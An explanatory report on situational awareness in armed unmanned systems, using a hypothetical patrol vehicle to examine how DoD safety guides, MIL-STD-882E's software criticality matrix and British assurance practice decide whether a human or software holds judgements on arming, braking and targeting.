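# Situational awareness in armed unmanned systems: which safety-critical judgements rest with a human and which with a machine

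## The systems, the safety terms and the two possible holders of awareness

An armed unmanned system is a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or fixed device that carries a weapon and has no operator aboard. A remote operator, software, or both together may direct it. A tank crew learns much of what it needs to know by looking and listening. In an unmanned system, sensors have to collect that knowledge, and it has to reach the person or software that decides what the system does next. Safety engineers call this knowledge situational awareness and count its loss among the causes of accidents.

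A tracked ground vehicle with a machine gun patrols the perimeter road of a base. At almost every moment of its use, a person or software must judge whether the weapon is safe, whether the path is clear, and whether a figure by the fence is a target. A mistake can kill a mechanic servicing the weapon, a sentry in the vehicle's path, or a farmer by the fence. Engineers decide who or what will make each judgement when they design the vehicle, and they need a common vocabulary to do so. Much of that vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) and its update, the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021).

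The 2007 guide covers electro-mechanical systems that have no human operator aboard and that their designers intend to recover after use, together with the control station. It includes ground vehicles, aircraft, surface vessels, underwater vehicles, unattended munitions and sensors, and manned vehicles that can run partly or wholly on their own, but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. Recovery matters to safety because people have to approach a vehicle that may have been damaged or contaminated while out of sight. The 2021 guide's glossary no longer contains the condition that designers intend to recover the system, and one of its precepts covers safe recovery only "if recovery is intended". The 2021 definition therefore includes drones built to crash into their targets, which the 2007 definition excluded.

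### Hazards, mishaps and risk

System safety is the engineering discipline that finds hazards in a system and reduces their risk to a level that an accountable authority accepts. A hazard is a condition that can cause harm, and a mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, damage or loss. Causal factors are the circumstances that turn a hazard into a mishap. In a 2007 example from the Department of Defense, aircraft fuel is the source of the hazard, a leak and a spark are the causal factors, and the fire is the mishap. On the patrol vehicle, a loaded gun in the maintenance shed is a hazard, a false "safe" light on the console is a causal factor, and a burst of gunfire across the shed is the mishap.

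Mishap risk combines the severity of an outcome with its probability. In this discipline, "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is weaker than the everyday sense of the word. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and the definition the Department adopted in 2007 includes a reminder that the user is the person exposed to the risk.

A function is safety-critical if its failure or incorrect operation leads directly to a serious mishap. The gun's firing circuit and the vehicle's brakes plainly qualify. Software that only supplies information is harder to classify. A screen that shows the gun's status cannot fire it, but an operator who believes a false reading may send the mechanic in front of the muzzle. The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2021 that a machine can influence a safety decision merely by supplying the information a human uses to make it. How strictly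 engineers must test such software depends on how much control it has over the hazard and how bad the outcome could be.

Both guides list typical mishaps as a starting point for a programme's own analysis.

| Department of Defense, 2007 | Department of Defense, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Unintended or abnormal movement | Unintended or abnormal operation, or degraded performance |
| Inadvertent firing or release of weapons | Inadvertent firing or release of weapons |
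| Firing on unintended targets | Firing on unintended targets |
| Damage to the system from its own weapon | Damage to the system from its own weapon |
| Vehicle collision | Vehicle collision |
| Injury to personnel | (no entry) |
| Damage to equipment | (no entry) |
| Damage to the environment | (no entry; left to the services' own environmental policy) |
| Loss of the vehicle | (no entry) |

The shorter list is arguably tidier because it drops four entries that are kinds of harm and keeps five that are mostly events that cause harm. The three questions about the patrol vehicle correspond to entries on both lists: inadvertent firing, abnormal movement or collision, and firing on unintended targets.

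Situational awareness appears one level below both lists, among the safety concerns that can lead to a mishap. The earlier guide has 18 of these concerns and the later one has 13. Both sets include lost or inadequate awareness, erroneous target discrimination, and uncertainty about whether the system is in a safe condition. In 2021 the Department added four concerns about the performance of software rather than people. One is that the data a system encounters on a mission may differ from its training data. Another is that the system may execute an order using criteria it derived for itself.

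### States and modes

A state is a condition of the system's design, such as "weapon armed". A mode is a phase of the system's use, such as maintenance, transit or engagement. A system occupies one state at a time, and engineers judge whether that state is safe in a given mode. Both guides give the example of "weapons armed", which is unsafe during logistics and before deployment but safe, "except to the enemy", when the system engages a target.

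The 2021 guide gives two contradictory definitions of a safe state. The body of the text defines it as an acceptable level of risk for the mode and environment, while the glossary defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. No armed weapon can meet the glossary definition, so a weapons programme can apply only the one in the body. People need to know more to apply that definition. The mechanic who approaches the vehicle needs to know both that the gun is armed and that the vehicle has left its engagement mode, and could be right about one and wrong about the other. The 2007 glossary calls being wrong about the mode "mode confusion".

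This gets difficult during transitions. In *Safety of Unmanned Systems*, a 2008 Navy briefing, Demmick gave the example of a drone that loses its radio link after energising its weapons and receiving a command to fire. It follows its lost-link instructions and turns for home, but the link returns on the way. It is then unclear what state the weapons are in and whether the drone will carry out the old command. The 2007 precept on the subject requires the system to move to a predetermined and expected state when the link fails, so that whoever regains control can anticipate its condition. Under a companion precept, people should consider the system unsafe until they, or the software in control, can verify a safe state.

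All of this assumes that engineers can list the states and modes in advance. The Department conceded in 2021 that machines that learn may create new states and modes, which would prevent a thorough analysis by the standard process.

### Three levels of awareness

The usual definition of situational awareness comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements in an environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the future. The Department of Defense used the same three levels in 2007.

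On the patrol vehicle, perception means detecting a warm, upright shape beside the road, eighty metres ahead. Comprehension means recognising that the shape is a soldier from the base, mending the fence with his back to the vehicle. Projection means estimating that he will step backwards onto the road at about the time the vehicle arrives. The levels can fail separately. A sharp-eyed operator with a good camera may still mistake the soldier for an intruder, and an operator who recognises him may still misjudge where he will be in six seconds.

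The definition does not require the holder of awareness to be human. Software can detect a shape, assign it to a class and extrapolate its path, which seem to correspond to the three levels. Whether assigning a class amounts to comprehension is much harder to decide, and the definition settles neither that question nor how much awareness is enough. The Department of Defense called the variety of interpretations of "adequate" awareness a key problem for practitioners, and its working group added more concrete terms under the heading "information, intelligence, and method of control". Information is the knowledge or data needed for safe operation. Intelligence is the unmanned system's capacity to acquire, comprehend and apply information. Method of control is how the operator directs the system, from remote control by direct sight, through teleoperation by video, to semi-autonomous and fully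 autonomous operation.

The guide that set out these terms also claimed that as direct human control decreases, the information that the system must gather, and then send or use on the spot, increases exponentially. An increase is plausible, because a soldier who steers the vehicle while walking behind it supplies most of the awareness himself, and software that replaces him must get all of it from sensors. The accompanying graph doesn't establish that the increase is exponential, since it is a sketch of awareness against level of control, without measurements. The guide also acknowledged that no quantifiable data existed on how many unmanned systems one person can operate, or on the point at which information saturates an operator.

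The 2021 update did little to clarify this. The precept that had called for information, intelligence and method of control now calls for "command and control for safe operations". The revised glossary has no entry for situational awareness, although the text relies on the idea repeatedly, for instance when it requires a human commander to have enough awareness and response time to take back authority.

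### Who commands and who controls

Awareness and authority are separate, and a designer has to assign both. The 2021 guide has separate terms for two kinds of authority. The command entity is the human with authority to direct the system and to grant, transfer or withdraw control of it. The control entity is the human or software that the command entity has authorised to control the system. An operator is a human control entity. If the duty officer at the base assigns the patrol vehicle to a sergeant at a console, the officer is the command entity and the sergeant is the operator. If the officer later gives the night patrol to the navigation software, the software becomes the control entity and the vehicle has no operator, but the officer remains the command entity.

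In 2007 the Department wrote of "authorized" and "controlling" entities, either of which could be a person or a machine, because a human controller "may no longer be a valid assumption" as autonomy increased. A person at a remote console might control a vehicle, but so might the vehicle's own software or a second unmanned system on the same network. Rules addressed to "the operator" would not have covered cases with no operator.

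Because of this neutrality, the rule on firing did not guarantee that a human would take part. It required at least two independent, validated messages from the authorised entity, in the proper sequence, but that entity could be another machine. The messages could not both originate on the platform that carried the weapon, and together these requirements protected against a stray signal or a single fault. Demmick (2016), in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, classed the lack of a guaranteed human role as a critical gap, since the existing guidance let autonomous systems take over any function and did not ensure a human in the loop at any level.

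The 2021 remedy did not specify whether the control entity is a human or a machine, but it required the command entity to be human. The Department repeated, almost word for word, that it may no longer be valid to assume a human controller. It also asked programme offices to ensure that no system can subvert authorised human command. Weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of the control entity under preconfigured criteria that the operator has established or verified. Software may therefore give the final consent to fire under those criteria.

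The 2021 guide is inconsistent about which entity can authorise another control entity. Its introduction gives this power to the control entity, while its glossary reserves it for the command entity. Under the introduction's wording, navigation software could hand control of the vehicle to other software without a human decision. The glossary's wording fits better with the Department's statement that humans command at all levels of the hierarchy.

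Engineers classify human supervision of a function by the person's place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop approves each action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop can stop actions under way. When the human is outside the loop, the machine completes the task without further intervention. One vehicle can combine all three, because each describes the supervision of a single function. The sergeant approves each burst of fire, watches the driving with a hand near the stop button, and leaves battery management to the software. The Department of Defense stated that no unmanned system is fully autonomous, although such systems can perform autonomous functions.

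In the 2021 guide, "in the loop" also covers advance approval of a set of targets that the machine may then engage, so the term can mean less human involvement than it seems to. If a person approves a set of targets at noon and one of them surrenders at two o'clock, the approval does not take the surrender into account. In 2007 the Department had already warned that a weapon could be delivered to a target that was no longer hostile, when a human present might have noticed the change.

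### How the guides arose and what force they have

The work began with ground robots. *Safety of Unmanned Systems* (Kratovil, 2006), an earlier Navy briefing, reported that the coordinator of the Pentagon's joint robotics programme had asked the Navy in fiscal year 2005 for safety guidance common to all robotic projects. A Pentagon safety task force then extended the effort to all unmanned systems. Three workshops followed in March, May and June 2006, the first with 300 attendees. Six working groups drawn from government, industry and universities drafted the text. Kratovil reported that the groups had about 60 experts in total, while Demmick later gave a figure of about 80.

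The group on situational awareness had two topics, the human-machine interface and the machine-machine interface, so the drafters considered machines as recipients of awareness from the start.

The guide, dated 27 June 2007, contained 30 precepts: 6 for programme management, 5 for operation and 19 for design. A separate study compared them with more than 115 policy documents and found that 12 had no counterpart in either departmental or service policy. The precept on information, intelligence and method of control was the only one never mapped to policy.

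Both guides are guidance, not law, and Kratovil recorded that the sponsors had insisted on this from the beginning. In the 2007 text, "shall" and "should" indicate only how concerned the safety community was about a point. Even so, an under secretary of defense sent the 2007 guide to the services on 17 July 2007 and made its precepts a special-interest item in reviews of the largest programmes. Demmick expected it to become a military handbook during 2008, which would have given it a more permanent status. Eight years later he still described the 2007 document as the existing guidance and found that it lacked engineering advice on artificial intelligence.

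The August 2021 update has 36 precepts (9 for programmes, 12 for operation and 15 for design), all phrased with "should". It supplements the military standard on system safety, MIL-STD-882E, and does not change the Department's separate directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. A programme may depart from a precept, but it should record its engineering reasons, and the authority that accepts the system's risk should review and approve any risk the departure adds.

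## How engineers decide who must hold a judgement

Engineers who allocate a judgement have to decide who is aware of the situation, who has authority to act on it, and who is responsible for the result. These can be three different parties, though people often conflate them. A design that gives a person only awareness, authority or responsibility can look safer than it is.

### A veto on old video

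Suppose the patrol vehicle's software selects a target, proposes a shot and fires five seconds later unless the sergeant at the console vetoes it. The figures in this example are invented. The video takes three seconds to reach his screen, he needs two seconds to recognise what he sees and press the button, and the veto takes another second to reach the vehicle. Even if he doesn't hesitate, his veto arrives one second after the software fires.

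A longer wait solves only part of the problem. With twenty seconds the sergeant can study the proposed target, but he still can't respond to anything that happens in the last six seconds before the gun fires. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than eight metres in that time, enough to come out from behind a shed and into the line of fire. The sergeant has authority over the shot but lacks the awareness to use it well. The software has more recent information, but it may be unable to tell a farmer from an intruder.

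A veto also works badly when the radio link fails, because the sergeant's message never arrives and the gun fires. If the software needed his approval instead, the gun would not fire when the link failed. The video would still be delayed, though, so he could approve a shot at a scene that has changed.

Someone must also be accountable for the result, both before and after the shot. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, a designated authority must accept a system's known risks before the programme exposes anyone to them. If a risk is High or Serious, the top two of four levels, a representative of the users must also formally agree. After a wrongful death, an inquiry would probably start with the sergeant, since he held the veto. But the engineers chose a design with that delay, and a senior official accepted the risk it created.

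A sound allocation gives authority to a party that has the awareness to use it, and settles in advance who accepts the remaining risk.

### From the mishap to the evidence

MIL-STD-882E provides the framework for this work. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the version with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as active and most current, and GlobalSpec's document history showed nothing newer in September 2026. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in a Pentagon briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Change 1 added the mitigation of civilian harm. They also reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Department could revise it as 882F, cancel it or adopt a non-government standard. The software tables discussed below come from the 2012 text, and DeLuca and Vega mentioned no change to them.

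JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide by the US armed services' software-safety authorities, sets out how engineers get from a hazard to a software requirement. The engineers identify hazards and their causes, break the system into functions, record the consequences if each function fails, and rate their severity. They then assign the functions that matter for safety to subsystems and software, and rate how critical each piece of software is.

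To allocate a judgement, engineers also have to establish what someone needs to know. Adding those questions to the sequence gives six steps:

1. Name the mishap.
2. Find the functions that could cause it, either by failing to operate or by operating wrongly.
3. State the judgement that each function needs.
4. List the information that the judgement needs, including how accurate and how recent it must be.
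5. Work out who can have that information in time to act on it.
6. Decide what evidence would show that they do have it.

In the case of the soldier mending the fence beside the patrol road, the mishap is that the vehicle runs him down, and the function that could cause it is braking. The judgement is whether anyone is in the vehicle's path or will be when it arrives. Making it requires knowing the soldier's position and movement, the vehicle's speed and the grip of the surface. The sergeant sees all of this three seconds late, while sensors on the vehicle may detect the soldier within a fraction of a second.

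This makes the software a candidate, but doesn't show that it is good enough. To show that, the engineers would have to run trials in which people step onto the road at night, in rain and from behind obstructions, and record how early the system detects them and how often it misses them. If the engineers had chosen the sergeant, they would need comparable evidence about him, from tests of his awareness at a realistic workload.

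Sometimes nobody passes the fifth step, for example because a tall hedge hides a person from every camera until the vehicle is too close to stop. The engineers then have to change the design, and MIL-STD-882E ranks their options by effectiveness. The most effective is to remove the hazard, followed by design changes that reduce the severity or probability of the mishap, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The standard discourages programmes from relying on that final group alone for hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone.

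A trained operator who watches for warnings and follows a procedure is near the bottom of the standard's ranking of remedies. Adding a person to the loop is therefore a weak remedy unless something else supports it, even though it often looks like the cautious choice. Removing or reducing the hazard itself would be better.

### Criteria for choosing the holder

The time available for a judgement often rules out either the human or the machine. Hall (2017) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that the United States has for decades had defensive systems that use lethal force autonomously, such as the Phalanx gun, which protects ships against missiles. He added that their record suggests a need for safeguards against civilian casualties, premature fire and attacks on friendly forces. Engineers can also allow more time for a judgement by slowing the vehicle or by letting a sergeant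 approve a sector of fire before the patrol begins, though the sergeant must then rely on older information.

The quality of the link determines how much a remote person can know and whether their commands arrive. Hall quoted a 2015 Pentagon assessment that recommended coupling people tightly to a machine where human perception or thinking is better than the machine's and the risk to troops is acceptable. It recommended looser coupling where people are less effective, or where the mission is too dangerous for them and remote control isn't feasible. The second recommendation needs care because a jammed link is good evidence that the sergeant can't make a judgement, but not that the software can. If neither can, the vehicle should not fire.

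Whether a human or a machine is better placed to sense something depends partly on where the information is. A laser on an unmanned vehicle can measure the distance to a figure by a fence far better than a sergeant can estimate it from a screen. But the sergeant may know from the duty log that a repair crew is out, which no sensor on the vehicle can detect. Many judgements need both kinds of information, so engineers must either send the missing information to wherever the decision is made or split the judgement between the human and the machine.

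Severity seldom helps engineers choose between a human and a machine for a judgement on an armed vehicle, because MIL-STD-882E places any mishap that could cause a death in its top severity category. Higher severity does mean that either choice needs more evidence to support it, and it is a reason to require two independent checks.

Verifiability is whether engineers can show, before use, that the person or machine holding a judgement will perform it properly. They can test a relay exhaustively and analyse a short program line by line, but they can verify much less about software that learned its behaviour from data. The Department of Defense suggested in 2021 that designers place a "deterministic checkpoint" between a complex function and its effects, where a person or simple, verifiable software reviews what the function proposes. On the patrol vehicle, a checkpoint could compare each planned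 shot with limits on time, place and direction of fire, then pass the plan and the result to the sergeant for a decision. The checkpoint can establish that the gun points into the permitted sector, but not that the person in that sector is a lawful target.

Law and policy may reserve a judgement for people whatever the other criteria suggest. DeLuca and Vega summarised the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as requiring that such systems let commanders and operators maintain judgement over the use of force. Hall left it to policymakers to decide which decisions people must keep. Engineers therefore don't set this criterion, and it may become stricter, since a Senate panel has approved draft rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Where a rule reserves a decision for a human, engineers can't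 assign it to software, however well the software performs in tests. Such a rule doesn't ensure that the human has the awareness to decide, and the sergeant with old video might satisfy its wording while being unable to exercise any real judgement.

### What comparisons of people and machines add

A 1951 human-factors report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, computing, and doing many things at once.

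The list is a useful first check on the criteria of time and sensing, but parts of it are out of date. A thermal camera finds a warm body in the dark better than the human eye, and software now recognises many patterns that only people could recognise in 1951. The list is also too coarse for a judgement such as target selection, which combines several of the listed skills.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. On the patrol vehicle, software might collect the images and classify a figure almost entirely by itself, then recommend a response, while only the sergeant can fire. Calling this vehicle "human-controlled" would be misleading about the first two stages, because software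 has already selected much of what the sergeant knows about the target.

The three researchers also proposed that designers evaluating such a system first consider how the automation affects the person, including workload, awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong outcome would be.

The main objection to allocating judgements by comparative skill is that it treats the task as fixed, when giving part of it to one party changes what the other has to do. Once software draws boxes around possible intruders, the sergeant spends less time searching the fence line and more time checking boxes. He may get better at rejecting false alarms and worse at noticing someone the software has missed. The software's task also changes if the sergeant trusts the automatic brakes and orders faster patrols, because the brakes then have less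 time to work. A skill that made a person the better choice can also fade when he stops using it. The Arms Control Association reported that one provision in the Senate draft would have the Pentagon assess how the use of AI affects "essential warfighter skills".

*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, draws on interviews with people from the Ministry of Defence and industry. It reports that some developers of autonomous ships and cars left out manual controls because they assumed their systems would never need them. The developers later had to retrofit the controls or abandon trials. The interviewees agreed that autonomy should be adjustable, like the volume on a radio.

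Given this objection, engineers cannot use Fitts's list by itself. They can still use the six steps, as long as the evidence at the last step comes from the person and the software working together under the conditions the allocation creates.

### Software control and level of rigour

The usual rating by severity and probability doesn't work for software, because engineers can't estimate a software function's probability of failure from historical data the way they can for a valve or a relay. MIL-STD-882E therefore replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hazard. It defines five categories of control, some of which cover software that only informs people.

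| Control category | Software that acts | Software that informs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of planned detection and intervention in time | (no entry) |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene | Displays information on which an operator must immediately take a predetermined action |
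| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, with redundant, independent protection | Generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, with redundant, independent protection |
| 4. Influential | (no entry) | Generates safety-related information for decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware | Provides no information that matters for safety |

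The wording for urgent displays in the semi-autonomous category includes the assumption that the time available "does not exceed" the time the control entity needs to respond. This looks like a drafting slip, since it would leave the operator with no time to spare and possibly too little. The drafters presumably meant the reverse. A programme that copied the sentence into its requirements could approve an alarm that sounds too late.

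The standard uses the term "control entity" but omits it from its list of definitions. The 2021 guide's definition includes software, so a second piece of software could complete the command in the redundant category. A programme that requires a person to complete it should state this explicitly.

The categories form the rows of the software safety criticality matrix, and the severity of the possible mishap forms its columns. Catastrophic means a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical includes permanent partial disability and injuries that may put at least three people in hospital. Marginal covers injuries that cause at least one lost working day, and Negligible covers lesser injuries. Each cell gives a criticality index from 1, which requires the most demanding treatment, to 5, which requires none.

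| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, meaning the depth of analysis and testing. At index 4 the programme tests the software specifically for safety. At index 3 the testing is more thorough, and engineers also analyse the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. A programme that skips the tasks for index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High. Its manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for someone to accept a High risk.

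Suppose an error in a software function could kill, and a person has to complete the software's command, with redundant protection in place. The index is 2. If the engineers let the software act by itself, with time for an independent mechanism to intervene, the index becomes 1, and they also have to analyse the code. If they remove the possibility of intervention, the index stays at 1, because the matrix has no stricter level. For lethal hazards, then, the level of rigour rises when a person no longer completes the command, but it is the same for supervised software and software that nobody can stop.

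The matrix also determines how much checking to do, but not what the engineers should build. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on applying a car-safety standard to military vehicles, criticises the military standard in its abstract because it does little to define specific mitigation strategies matched to the level of risk. The checking may also be inadequate for newer software. In 2021, the Department of Defense expected that the techniques behind the level-of-rigour tasks would probably become insufficient for autonomous functions, and that any shortfall could prevent certification. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a briefing that covered the Army's release of equipment to its units, likewise described current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to systems with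 AI.

### Arming, braking and target recommendation compared

An error in any of the patrol vehicle's three functions could kill someone, so all three belong in the Catastrophic column. Their categories depend on design details.

The software may prepare the gun for arming, but a person has to turn a key to complete the command, and independent interlocks keep the gun safe if the software fails. This arrangement is in the redundant category and has an index of 2. The key alone is not enough, because the category also requires redundant protection against each hazardous condition. If the engineers let the software arm the gun whenever the vehicle leaves the gate, with an independent circuit that can still disarm it in time, the function becomes semi-autonomous and the index rises to 1.

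The braking software has to act before the sergeant could. It counts as autonomous if nothing else can stop the vehicle in time, and semi-autonomous if, for example, a separate proximity sensor can cut the power before contact. The index is 1 in both cases. Lowering the speed limit would make stopping easier, but it wouldn't move the function to a less severe column, because a heavy tracked vehicle can kill at walking pace.

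Target recommendation is harder to classify. The software marks a figure as hostile and the sergeant decides whether to fire. Information that could lead the sergeant to kill the wrong person is safety-critical, which points to the redundant category and an index of 2. The influential category covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible outcomes. A programme could still argue that the software is merely influential, with an index of 3, since no shot follows if the sergeant does nothing. It could cite the matrix, which has an entry for influential software with Catastrophic outcomes, although by strict definition that combination should never occur.

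If no redundant, independent source supports the recommendation, it doesn't qualify for the redundant category either. No category then fits well, and a cautious engineer would treat the recommendation as semi-autonomous.

| Function | Arrangement | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming | Person completes the command, with redundant interlocks | 3 | 2 |
| Arming | Software arms; an independent circuit can disarm in time | 2 | 1 |
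| Braking | Software brakes; an independent sensor can cut power in time | 2 | 1 |
| Braking | Software brakes; nothing else can intervene in time | 1 | 1 |
| Target recommendation | Sergeant decides, with redundant, independent sources | 3 | 2 |
| Target recommendation | Programme argues that the information is merely influential | 4 | 3 |
| Target recommendation | Sergeant decides, with no independent source | 2, on a cautious reading | 1 |

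The braking software gets the strictest treatment in either form and the target recommender can get the mildest, even though telling a farmer from an intruder is probably the harder judgement. This is because the matrix measures control, not difficulty. It also lowers the index when a person takes part, even if nobody has tested whether that person knows enough to catch an error. If the sergeant accepts nearly every recommendation, the software has more influence over the shot than its category suggests. The lower index is justified only when the last two of the six steps have shown that he has independent information and time to use it.

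The sergeant's veto has a similar weakness. With a six-second delay and a five-second wait, the firing function is autonomous in practice, although the time allowed for a veto makes it look semi-autonomous. Misclassifying it wouldn't change the level of rigour, because the index is 1 either way.

### The British division between equipment and people

The British armed forces assign these questions to different organisations. Spayne and colleagues explain that in the Royal Navy, the authorities responsible for equipment have to show that it is "safe to operate". They do this in a safety case, a documented argument with supporting evidence, and the Naval Authority certifies the result. Training authorities and commanding officers have to ensure that people "operate safely". Spayne and colleagues compare this with driving in Britain, where a car needs a test certificate and its driver needs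 a licence.

Senior individuals called duty holders are responsible for the risks. They must keep them as low as reasonably practicable, and may accept a departure from normal rules for military gain. The more severe the risk to life, the more senior the duty holder who must approve it. Commanding officers handle minor risks. In an emergency, they can also deliberately breach the rules without prior consent, but they remain accountable for the consequences.

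American practice also ties risk acceptance to rank, but local rules can change which rank applies. Finding out who is responsible for accepting a risk therefore requires reading the local matrix as well as the national standard. According to the Department of the Air Force, the commander of one Air Force test complex must approve High risks. Risks that MIL-STD-882E calls Serious count as Medium at that complex, and the commander or director of a group or division can accept them.

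The British split works well while equipment behaves predictably and people make the judgements. On the patrol vehicle, the equipment authority could take responsibility for the brakes and the training authority for the sergeant's driving. When learned software decides when to brake, it takes over part of the sergeant's job, but no driving examiner can test it in the usual way. Spayne and colleagues argue that conventional software certification can't assess the unpredictable behaviour of learned software, and that organisations set up to train humans lack the expertise to validate training data. They propose a third category for equipment that is "safe to operate itself safely". Such equipment would first receive interim accreditation for a specific environment, and full accreditation only after extensive use. The authorities could withdraw accreditation at any time.

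The proposal identifies a real gap in who checks the software, but the authors call their assurance model hypothetical and were still testing it through interviews. It also only partly settles who is responsible. In one example, a ship's software seals a burning compartment and floods it with gas to save the ship, killing the engineers inside. The authors note that this decision may need to be justified in court and that software isn't accountable in the way a human is. A certificate wouldn't change that, so a duty holder would still have to accept the risk before the ship sailed.

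In their model, the buyer decides whether to continue the project after considering which functions need autonomy, given the cost. The patrol vehicle's brakes probably do, because no remote operator can apply them in time. Arming probably doesn't, because someone at the gate has time to turn a key.

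## When a human operator's awareness is good enough

If a person still arms the system by turning a key, engineers have to show that the person knows enough to do so safely. "Adequate awareness" is too vague for a test plan, because two competent testers could watch the same operator and disagree about whether he had it. Engineers make it testable by listing the facts the task depends on and setting limits on how wrong the operator may be about each one, how old his information may be, how long he may take to respond, and how busy he may be during the task.

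### What the operator has to know

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide lists what counts as adequate mission information, including the mission's objectives, the rules of engagement, intelligence, the weather, the vehicle's position and its distance from other users, the status of weapons and sensors, and known anomalies. The list is a good check against omissions, but its entries are only topics. A tester would need to know, for example, whether "weapon status" means a light on the console or a reading from the firing circuit half a second ago.

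Suppose the sergeant arms the patrol vehicle's gun from his console while watching the gate by video. He might need to know the following, though the limits are illustrative.

| What the sergeant must know | Level of awareness | Limit on error | Oldest acceptable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the gun is safe or armed | Perception | No wrong answers | 1 second |
| How many people are in the gun's danger area | Perception | Nobody missed | 3 seconds |
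| Whether the vehicle's mode permits arming | Comprehension | No wrong answers | 1 second |
| Whether his last command took effect | Comprehension | No wrong answers | 1 second |
| Whether anyone will enter the danger area before arming finishes | Projection | Nobody missed; at most one false alarm in five | 3 seconds |

The fourth row comes from the 2007 guide, in which the Department of Defense wanted a system's responses to show whether it had received the operator's input and whether the input had the intended effect. The limit on false alarms is needed because a sergeant could otherwise avoid missing anyone by stopping every arming sequence, and the gun would never be armed.

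Engineers should base the required response time on the hazard, not on what operators achieve in early trials. Suppose they mark out a strip 15 metres wide around the danger area, and the sergeant must stop the arming sequence if anyone steps into it. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses the strip in 10.7 seconds. The delays from the veto example, three seconds for the video and one for the command, leave the sergeant 6.7 seconds to respond, so the engineers might set the limit at five.

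Someone running at five metres per second crosses the strip in three seconds. The delays alone take four seconds, so the sergeant would be too late even if he reacted instantly. Since no requirement on him can solve this, the engineers would need a fence, a wider strip, or a sensor on the vehicle that stops the sequence without him.

### A sample requirement

A requirement for this task might read as follows, again with illustrative figures:

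> Before arming the gun of one patrol vehicle at the gate, a qualified operator shall correctly report the gun's state, the vehicle's mode and the number of people in the danger area. If a person enters the 15-metre strip during the arming sequence, the operator shall send the stop command within 5 seconds of the person appearing on the screen. The operator shall meet these limits after two hours on watch, in daylight, darkness and rain, with video 3 seconds old and commands that take 1 second to arrive. Tasks shall occupy the operator for no more than 70 per cent of the watch. The programme shall verify this in 59 simulated watches, each with a different operator and one person entering the strip at a moment the operator cannot predict. No operator shall fail. If the video is more than 3 seconds old, or the vehicle cannot confirm its own state, the system shall reject the arming command.

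Some research supports the workload limit. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. It adds that awareness can also suffer when operators have too little to do and get bored. The sample test therefore comes after two hours on watch rather than at the start of a shift.

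Fifty-nine is the smallest number of trials that can support a success rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided operators succeed in all of them. If they failed 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. A 95 per cent success rate still allows one failure in twenty, which is a lot when a failure could put someone in front of a live gun. Supporting a rate of 99 per cent would take 299 trials without a failure, and 99.9 per cent would take 2,995. Running more trials with the same few operators wouldn't solve this, because one person's trials tend to resemble each other.

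Trials can show that the sergeant's task is feasible and can expose a bad display. They can't show that he will almost never fail, because no programme is likely to put 3,000 operators through a simulator. The interlocks have to guard against the failures that trials can't rule out, and the last sentence of the requirement probably matters more than any of the limits on the sergeant. The 2007 guide likewise advises programmes to plan for the loss of information that an operation needs.

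### Finding out what an operator knows

The sample requirement makes the sergeant report what he knows. Real operators seldom do this, and researchers have developed several ways of finding out what they know. Suppose the console falsely shows the gun as safe and the sergeant believes it.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, would probably catch the error. Testers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask questions such as "Is the gun armed?" or "Who will reach the gate next?" They compare the answers with the simulator's record. When the sergeant answers that the gun is safe and the record shows that it is armed, the testers know exactly which fact he had wrong. The method can test all three levels of awareness, but it requires a simulation that testers can pause. It also relies on memory, so it may underrate an operator who doesn't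 memorise the gun's status because he can check it at a glance.

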